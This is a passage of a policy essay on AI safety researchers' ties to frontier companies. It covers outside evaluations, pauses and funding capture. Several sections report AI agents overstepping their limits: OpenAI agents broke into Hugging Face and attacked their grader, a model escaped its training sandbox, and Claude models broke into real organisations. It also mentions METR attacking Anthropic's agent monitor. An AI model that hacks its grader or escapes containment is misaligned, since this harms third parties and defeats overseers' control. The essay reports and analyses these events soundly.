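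Sutskever also led the superalignment team with Jan Leike. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. His account fits Raemon's complaint that the team got nothing close to the fifth of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised. A chip that runs alignment experiments can't serve customers at the same time, and no law or contract that outsiders could enforce protected the team's share.

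Amodei's "race to the top" theory would also predict Leike's move, because a company that neglected safety lost a leading researcher to a rival with a better reputation. Under that theory, OpenAI should then have taken more interest in safety. It did become stricter, but the clearest changes came two years later, after a disaster.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause alone if it lacked a significant lead over its rivals. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of complaints about the company, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker set of rules to satisfy the law, with no binding rules on how it uses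 its models internally.

Anthropic could defend the change with Alexander's argument that a careful company shouldn't hand its lead to a careless one. But a company feels most pressure to cut corners when its rivals are close, which is when the new policy lets it continue. The change also weakens 80,000 Hours' example of a careful company leading others, because rivals that copied Anthropic's promise could back away from theirs too.

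Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made, including strict filtering of biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks that in several cases other considerations, not always public, forced the decision. Outsiders therefore have trouble judging how much credit the company deserves, even for decisions they approve of.

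### Outside tests before release

METR, the non-profit that tests new models, might not exist without close ties. According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and it began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. People with that background know where to look and whom to ask, but they may also find it harder to embarrass former colleagues.

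Their access has grown. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR staff examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR was investigating whether AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Alexander's example of a careless developer had been Meta, which he called Facebook. Meta may now be following the example of more careful companies such as Anthropic, although a wish to look respectable would also explain its decision to take part.

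Some of this work had practical results. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and, METR reports, found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) also reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger that models might automate AI research. It published both the original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Few companies invite outsiders to criticise a document like this and then publish the criticism.

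The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, under voluntary agreements. The tests relied on both government support and close ties to the companies. Ministers wanted them done, but no British law could force an American company to hand over an unreleased model, so the institute needed the developers' consent.

Insiders and their former colleagues deserve a good deal of credit for outside testing, since they invented many of the tests and persuaded the companies to allow them. But a company gives up little by allowing a test until a tester finds something that should stop a release. METR's inspection in early 2026 didn't prevent the worst known failure at a frontier developer about four months later.

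### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents also targeted Modal Labs and were trying to get a higher score on the test. Amodei, who runs a rival company, says that the agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. No one was hurt, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar aims could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

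This was reward hacking, one of the problems that Amodei and his co-authors had listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ten years earlier. Two of the companies with the closest ties to safety research had therefore known about the problem for a decade without solving it, and had made their systems far more capable in the meantime.

OpenAI had also made avoidable mistakes. It ran the agents without their usual safety guardrails because it expected a sandbox, a sealed-off testing area, to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Its safety staff also noticed the attack later than the victim, Hugging Face, did. By OpenAI's account, it traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

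At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Amodei calls the incidents less severe than OpenAI's, but Anthropic didn't prevent them despite having by far the most safety staff of the four companies that Glass.ai examined.

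A count of known breaches can't show which company is safest. A developer with many safety researchers may look harder for breaches and be more willing to admit them, while one with few may never notice that its agents escaped. If so, closeness would make a company's record look worse even as its conduct improved. Hugging Face's announcement is more useful evidence because it didn't depend on OpenAI's honesty.

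### Why OpenAI stopped training

Before the attack, both companies had talked about slowing down, but neither stopped training in June. Early that month, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, not companies acting alone. A day later, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

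After the attack, people who work on AI signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop, and Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

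Even so, the letter shows that insiders were willing to speak. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, signed it and compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". But the letter appeared when the government was already interfering with releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that expects officials to interfere has a selfish reason to ask for clearer rules, so the letter can't be credited to safety researchers alone.

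Between July and November, OpenAI and Anthropic held back training or releases four times:

| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Training of frontier models | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet |
| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety standards |
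| November to January | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | A higher standard of safety, with no incident |

Axios reports that Altman said the attack forced the summer pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources to safety. The attack is the best explanation for the timing. Almost any company whose software had broken into another firm's computers would stop and repair it, if only to avoid being sued.

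The repairs were incomplete. OpenAI cut many of the connections through which a model in training could reach the internet, but kept some for routine jobs such as logging. On 20 September, one of its models used a configuration mistake to reach the internet, and the company stopped training for the rest of the month, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links this second pause to a problem, but a different one, the discovery that OpenAI's agents had been probing government websites.

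In October, OpenAI resumed training but cut its frontier models off from the live internet, giving them stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead. Before deciding to do this, it had its own agents attack the remaining connections, and they found weaknesses in almost every one, Business Standard reports.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and he questioned whether the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI made a version of the change anyway, which kept its models offline but not its researchers. Anthropic had started to restrict its newest models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI wasn't entirely alone and may have been following its rival's example.

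Safety researchers probably influenced the content of these reforms more than their timing. In its November post, OpenAI said that it now requires safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use) and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. A lawyer worried about another break-in would have asked for stronger security, but would hardly have thought to check whether a model's written reasoning reveals its plans. The response may have been better than a panicked one because OpenAI already employed people who had worked on these questions for years.

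The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence. Reuters reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such an agent is dangerous, but it is also hard to sell, especially a few months after the attack. Commercial caution would be enough to explain the decision, though someone still had to run the tests and report the result.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

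In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic could do on its own. The evaluators would watch how the company trains its models, check its safety practices and report incidents. He took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. No law required such access, and Anthropic promised it more than two weeks before signing a White House accord in which companies promised to work with external auditors.

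Of the events of 2026, this one comes closest to meeting the conditions for crediting insiders. Publicity still played a part, because Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The other was that AI had started to speed up its own development.

Anthropic began to keep the promise within five weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access and would publish their risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* puts the number of staff at six. They can see almost everything except user data, legal material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't forbid them to publish, but it can ask them to redact information in predetermined categories.

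thezvi, who called the original promise excellent, thinks that it has not fully survived contact with reality. In his view the companies are doing something good by letting evaluators in, but they aren't giving them all that employee-like access implies, because they have valuable secrets to protect. This seems a fair description of the exclusions. An evaluator who can't see a model's architecture can still learn whether the company ignored a warning, but may not be able to tell whether a new design makes the next warning more likely.

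Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Its other arrangements raise doubts about that independence. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what evaluators may see or settled how to pay them.

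On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic might have preferred to keep this quiet. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Amodei had called for a slowdown while METR was still doing its assessment. METR's assessment started before the embedded programme, but it shows what access can achieve, because nobody outside the company could have produced the estimate from public information.

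Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. He cited commercial secrecy and the danger of showing rivals how to go faster. The second reason is sound if you fear a race, but it also lets a company withhold the evidence people need to judge how fast it is racing. The finding had some commercial benefit too, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors like rapid progress.

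### Six weeks at the front

Amodei used to think that a pause would achieve little. In his September essay he says that the 2023 proposal made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His view is close to an argument that Alexander reconstructed in 2023, and doubted, that careful companies should race early and use their lead when it matters most.

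On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if safety work hadn't progressed enough by then. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior technical leaders, and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

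Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay, which makes it better evidence of care than OpenAI's pauses. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be substantial for competition, but it is less than an eighth of even the shorter period he thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

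METR's estimate makes the delay look even smaller. If Anthropic works twice as fast as it did a year ago and stops completely for six weeks, it still makes as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed. The company postponed only one stage of training, so it lost less progress than it would have in a full stop.

Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' public writing for years, distrusts any plan that lets the industry set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and winning that race when Amodei called for a slower one, and the leading company has less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down.

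This explains the call for a general slowdown better than it explains a delay that applied only to Anthropic. Still, the delay may not have cost the company much. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading can't show why investors bought, but it gives no sign that the delay put them off. Anthropic could delay for more than six weeks if investors really don't mind, and if they start to object, outsiders will learn whether the company stays cautious when its share price falls.

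### Promises without a referee

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei says that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public. He presents the new measures at his company, Anthropic, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wants a law that would let regulators block the training or release of dangerous models, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

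OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They suggest measuring progress towards each limit with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and other tests. But as Diario TI explains in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

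OpenAI said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Safety researchers inside OpenAI can't solve that problem, however good their relations with management, because they can't see what is happening at Google or xAI.

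## Do company money and jobs affect what safety researchers say?

Somebody outside the AI companies has to check whether the companies keep their promises. Many of the people best qualified to do this used to work for an AI company, hope to work for one, or live on grants from donors who own part of one. Critics of close ties suspect that these connections make researchers too gentle with the companies.

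Having financial ties to an AI company doesn't prove that they affect what a safety researcher says. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of American AI policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Similarly, a safety researcher is captured only if company money changes what she says for the worse. An engineer at Anthropic who calls a model safe after testing it properly isn't captured, even if her finding raises the value of her shares.

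Companies can also gain allies without changing anyone's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit company interests. Such a researcher is honest, but company money still affects who gets heard.

Money and jobs can reach researchers by several routes:

| Route | Who is exposed | What open criticism could cost them |
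|---|---|---|
| Investment | Donors who own part of a developer | Some of the value of their stake |
| Salary and shares | Company staff | Pay, promotion and shares they don't yet own outright |
| Grants | Non-profits and academics | The next grant |
| Access | Outside evaluators and academics | Use of unreleased models |
| Hope of a job | Students, officials and non-profit staff | An offer |

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

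The best-documented tie began with money going from the safety movement to a company. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it recommended the $30 million grant to OpenAI for which Landau-Taylor criticizes the movement. The grant would provide $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the company's work on safety and governance.

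Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from anything the money paid for. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research. Open Philanthropy thought that if very capable AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on risk. It also hoped that working closely with a leading laboratory would make safety research more respectable and help the careers of people who did it.

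The page ends with a frank disclosure that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page before publication. MIRI's staff did the same for Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), so this wasn't a special favour. But a funder is unlikely to publish its harshest judgement on a page that the recipient reads first.

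Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was eight times the $3.75 million that MIRI received over three years. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum still meant little to OpenAI, the company must have wanted the approval of a leading safety funder instead. A defender of the grant, writing in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, agrees that the money meant little to OpenAI and recalls Sam Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation, with "no worries if not".

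The case for the board seat in the same discussion is that Karnofsky kept raising safety and governance with OpenAI's leaders and pressed them to spend time on both. It is hard to establish what difference any one director makes, but he was well placed to try as one of four board members listed in an early 2018 statement by OpenAI.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, the safety movement's main funder, joined it that year. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman complained to her that it had harmed the company, according to The New York Times. Weeks later, she and other directors voted to dismiss him. Her ties to Open Philanthropy did not stop her from criticising the company, but she lost her seat when Altman returned.

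### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic's early investors came largely from the circle of people who fund AI safety research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds safety non-profits, led its first round of $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main donor, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022. After his exchange, FTX, collapsed, its administrators sold that stake for more than $1.3 billion, and the proceeds went to creditors rather than to safety research.

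Moskovitz's investment matters more today, because the foundation he funds still dominates the field. Transformer reported in late 2025 that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. A small group of donors with ties to effective altruism also pays for much of the training of new alignment researchers.

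If an organisation gets most of its budget from one foundation, its staff will wonder what that foundation dislikes, so Moskovitz wouldn't have to order anyone to soften their criticism of Anthropic. Some people in the movement say that grant seekers avoid anything that might embarrass the donor, and that it is safer to mix praise with criticism of Anthropic than to tell the company to stop. These are the impressions of people who disagree with Coefficient's choices, and rejected applicants can seldom prove why they were turned down.

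People also move between funders and companies. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025, and Joe Carlsmith, another senior figure at Open Philanthropy, followed later that year. According to Transformer, METR has hired former staff of Coefficient and 80,000 Hours, and most safety researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners at a frontier developer. A researcher who criticises Anthropic could therefore lose friends who work there, even if no one threatens her funding.

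Anthropic's staff may soon become the field's largest source of money. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had promised to match the staff's gifts. Anthropic's shares have traded on the stock market since November 2026, so their value is now public and charities that hold them can sell them much more easily. Not all the money will go to AI safety, but even $1 billion of it would be almost five times what Coefficient had spent on AI in about two years.

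This could make the field more independent or less so. Hundreds of donors with different tastes might fund groups that Coefficient rejects, and a group with several backers can risk annoying one of them. But all these donors would have the same employer, and their gifts would be worth more when its shares rose. A non-profit holding such shares could shrink its own budget by publishing a serious flaw in Claude or by campaigning for a law that slows Anthropic down. A gift of cash, or of shares that the non-profit sells at once, would avoid most of this problem.

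### What the tobacco comparison can show

Academics worried about company money before most safety groups had much of it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared big technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, cigarette makers promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with those who protected public health. They set up a research council that had spent over $130 million by 1986. Much of the research it funded was sound, but most had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. The people who approved grants, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and funded work that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds.

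Abdalla and Abdalla checked computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for financial ties to technology companies, mostly older firms such as Google and Microsoft but also OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 52% had received grants or awards directly from these companies. Among the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 58%, or 97% when student funding and past jobs were included.

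That last figure covers internships and consulting work many years old, and the researchers couldn't classify about a third of the ethics group. Their tables also show that 58% of professors who worked on AI of any kind had received direct funding, so those who wrote about ethics were about as likely to be funded as the rest. The study is about academia in general, and if it counts against safety researchers, it counts against AI ethics too. Abdalla and Abdalla note that Google sponsored FAccT, an AI ethics conference, in each of its first three years. An ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about a small group at that conference who were all very critical of corporate influence. When the researcher asked, a large share of them said they had been affiliated with DeepMind at some point.

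In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that academics depend on AI companies for more than grants. She says recent progress in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control, so academics need those companies to study modern AI. This gives the companies influence over what anyone knows about the technology. She compares the situation with the Cold War, when the American military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. Her argument applies closely to safety research, because a researcher who refuses a company's grant may still need the company for access to its unreleased models.

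Neither work shows that the money changed what researchers concluded. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies mean to sway academics. Tobacco companies' intentions became clear only after lawsuits exposed their internal documents. For tobacco, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero also compared conclusions directly, in a 1998 study of 106 review articles on passive smoking. Among reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 94% concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews.

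A similar study of AI safety could give reviewers risk assessments of the same model by people with and without company ties, and hide who wrote which. The study would be hard to run because people without ties rarely get to see the model. Until then, the best evidence is what safety researchers did when their views conflicted with the companies' interests.

### The fight over SB 1047

One such conflict came in 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm and Encode, then a youth group. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

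The safety movement's leading groups joined the fight over the bill and did not ask for something milder, which suggests that company money had not silenced them. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including companies that opposed the bill, signed a letter of support that September. Critics even accused the movement of profiting from regulation. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that sold safety testing, and he gave up his stake after opponents suggested the bill would bring it customers.

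This evidence is limited because Anthropic was never among the bill's firm opponents. It asked for changes in July, and Wiener removed a provision that would have let the state sue over poor safety practices before harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A group with friends at Anthropic could therefore back the amended bill without losing those friends. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

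SB 1047 was also a bill about catastrophe, so it shows that many safety researchers will oppose powerful companies over the danger that worries them most. It doesn't establish whether they would do the same over biased hiring software, an issue they care less about but on which companies may object to opposition just as much.

### Laws with company support

The companies' opposition is evidence against one common theory of capture, that safety researchers who call for strict rules serve the companies' interests. In 2023, Schneier on Security argued that rules Altman and Mark Zuckerberg wanted would be expensive to follow and would protect the leading companies from start-ups. But most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Using regulation to hurt competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews. *A Framework for the Private Governance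 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, also finds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep rivals out.

Most of Wei's interviewees didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy. They spoke in early 2024, before the fight over SB 1047 peaked, and the researchers chose them partly by convenience. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (getting officials to discuss some problems and ignore others) as an important source of industry influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially open to this because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise ask for help from the companies they are supposed to regulate.

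*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news stories published around four AI policy events. It found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common patterns was "narrative capture". Reporters write about lobbying more often than about its absence, so the total can't show how often companies get their way. The study is about the industry's influence on governments, and safety researchers are only one possible channel for that influence.

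After the veto, safety groups and an AI company supported the same bill. Encode sponsored California's SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. The law, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require audits or a way to shut a model down. Safety groups had asked for more in 2024 and lost, which suggests that they settled for a weaker bill rather than adopting the company's position.

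SB 813, another California bill, introduced in 2025, would let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models. The original version would also have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over harm their models caused. Companies have an obvious reason to want that protection, and the certifiers would depend on them for business. Wei and colleagues heard similar worries about today's auditors, who may have reasons to go easy on developers and who speak at the same events as them. A safety group with company money would have more to explain if it supported such a defence than Encode did over SB 53.

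Company money now directly funds the campaign for AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety rules. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, had started with over $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Advocates of regulation badly needed a rich ally, but an organisation that relies on Anthropic to defend one law will find it awkward to push for another that Anthropic opposes.

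### Policy fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that this network of advisers was drawing officials' attention away from existing harms and towards the risk of human extinction. They also said it was steering officials towards licensing rules that might favour OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy.

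The money came from a foundation, so this wasn't company funding in the ordinary sense, but the foundation's main donor owned part of Anthropic. A congressional office that gets a free adviser has little reason to ask where her ideas came from, though without the funding it might have had no expert at all. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that many such posts either have no public funding or need an outside body to pay for them.

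Technology companies were doing the same thing more directly. Wei and colleagues cite later Politico reporting that Google and Microsoft, among others, helped fund congressional staff who worked on AI. They also quote a former staffer who said that more technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. If so, an adviser could weaken a bill without trying to help her funder, just by explaining which parts would be hard to carry out.

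Placing an adviser gives her access, but it doesn't show that she changed anything. To prove influence, a reporter would need evidence such as drafts of a bill from before and after she arrived, with a change that served her funder. The fight over SB 1047 also makes it less likely that the safety movement as a whole wanted rules the leading companies would welcome.

### What staff say before and after they leave

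The most direct evidence that a job affects what researchers say comes from inside OpenAI. A former employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched researchers' papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most of their comments were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right, and that researchers avoided projects they doubted they could publish. A former researcher said it was much easier to make claims about how good AI would be than about its drawbacks. These accounts are anonymous and describe only one company. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspects that this would be harder now.

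Defenders of close ties reply that former staff often criticise their employers in public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. In June 2024, he and 12 others published an open letter asking AI companies to let employees warn the public about risks.

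But the letter's signatures also support the critics' case. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names, and most of those who gave theirs had already left the company they were writing about. If people speak freely only after they leave, their jobs probably affected what they said before. Part of the pattern may have another cause, since the people who disagree most with a company are also the most likely to leave it.

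Some safety researchers publicly criticise the company they work for, even when it could hurt their careers. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode said that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company the same day. He said that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career", but OpenAI kept him on.

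The other common defence is disclosure. Open Philanthropy told readers in 2017 who shared a house with whom, and Transformer names its funder. Readers can then allow for possible bias, but they can't tell from the disclosure how much to allow for. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only reveals that a problem exists, and want universities to consider cutting the financial ties, or at least severely limiting them.

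That separation would hurt safety researchers badly, because they would lose access to the newest models as well as the money. Abdalla and Abdalla admit that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies keep secret. They suggest laws that would force companies to open those systems to researchers who have no ties to the industry. Such a law would remove one of Scott Alexander's main reasons for staying friendly with the companies, since researchers could then examine a model without its developer's goodwill.

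## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

A safety researcher who has never taken a company's money could still harm the cause of AI ethics. Her warnings about extinction might take up newspaper space and ministers' time that would otherwise have gone to biased hiring programs, and her independence would not help the people those programs reject.

Critics often claim that it does. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused AI companies of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". An essay in Noema the same year argued that because people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, alarm about extinction could spread and draw regulators, the public and researchers away from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

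At least one AI company has also claimed that talk of existential risk distracts from current problems. Chomanski, Prunkl and their co-authors (2025) list Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, beside Timnit Gebru among those who argue this. The claim could be true, but a company that dislikes strict rules for its future models has a reason to make it whether or not it plans to address problems with its current ones.

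### A fixed pool or a growing one

Häggström treats AI safety and AI ethics as neighbouring fields that together make up a larger one, which covers all systematic thinking about what AI does to society. If the larger field has a fixed pool of attention and money, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But alarm about AI safety might also persuade people that the larger field matters. The pool would then grow, some of the growth would reach AI ethics, and AI ethics may end up better off.

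Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 40 about catastrophe and 60 about present harms. Then a frightening open letter appears, and the number about catastrophe rises to 70. If the newspaper still runs 100 articles, only 30 are about present harms. But if the editor becomes more interested in AI and runs 140, present harms get 70, ten more than before. Coverage of present harms grows whenever the total number of articles rises by more than the number about catastrophe.

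Even in the more optimistic version, the share of articles about present harms falls from 60% to 50%. Critics can therefore be right that attention has shifted towards catastrophe, even if defenders are right that ethics has never had so much attention. The number of articles probably matters more to newspaper readers, but a minister who has time for one bill cares more about which issue ranks first.

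Concern about catastrophe can also draw attention away from causes outside both AI safety and AI ethics. When the 80,000 Hours job board shifted further towards AI, for example, attention moved away from causes such as global health, not from AI ethics.

In 2024, Häggström thought that nobody had yet established which model fits AI safety and AI ethics. He is more confident in the abstract of the essay's 2026 version, a book chapter, where he writes that the perceived conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. The evidence supports him fairly well on public worry, but much less on money and official priorities.

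### After the 2023 letters

In one of the two preliminary studies that Häggström cites, Erich Grunewald looked at what happened to AI ethics after the open letters of 2023. Grunewald works on AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety camp. He examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and compared the dispute with similar ones among environmentalists.

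For the searches, he used data from January 2022 onwards and estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations connected with AI ethics, controlling for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. He estimated that interest in existential risk increased searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, and reduced searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics". These effects were small. For example, each standard deviation of extra interest in existential risk reduced searches for "copyright" by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move from the 50th percentile to about the 38th.

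The estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. Journalists reporting on the pause letter would often quote Bender against it, and readers would then look her up. The attention benefited her, but some of those readers may have learned about the quarrel without learning anything about bias.

The grants are easier to interpret. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, months after the letters, Ford gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, without giving a timetable.

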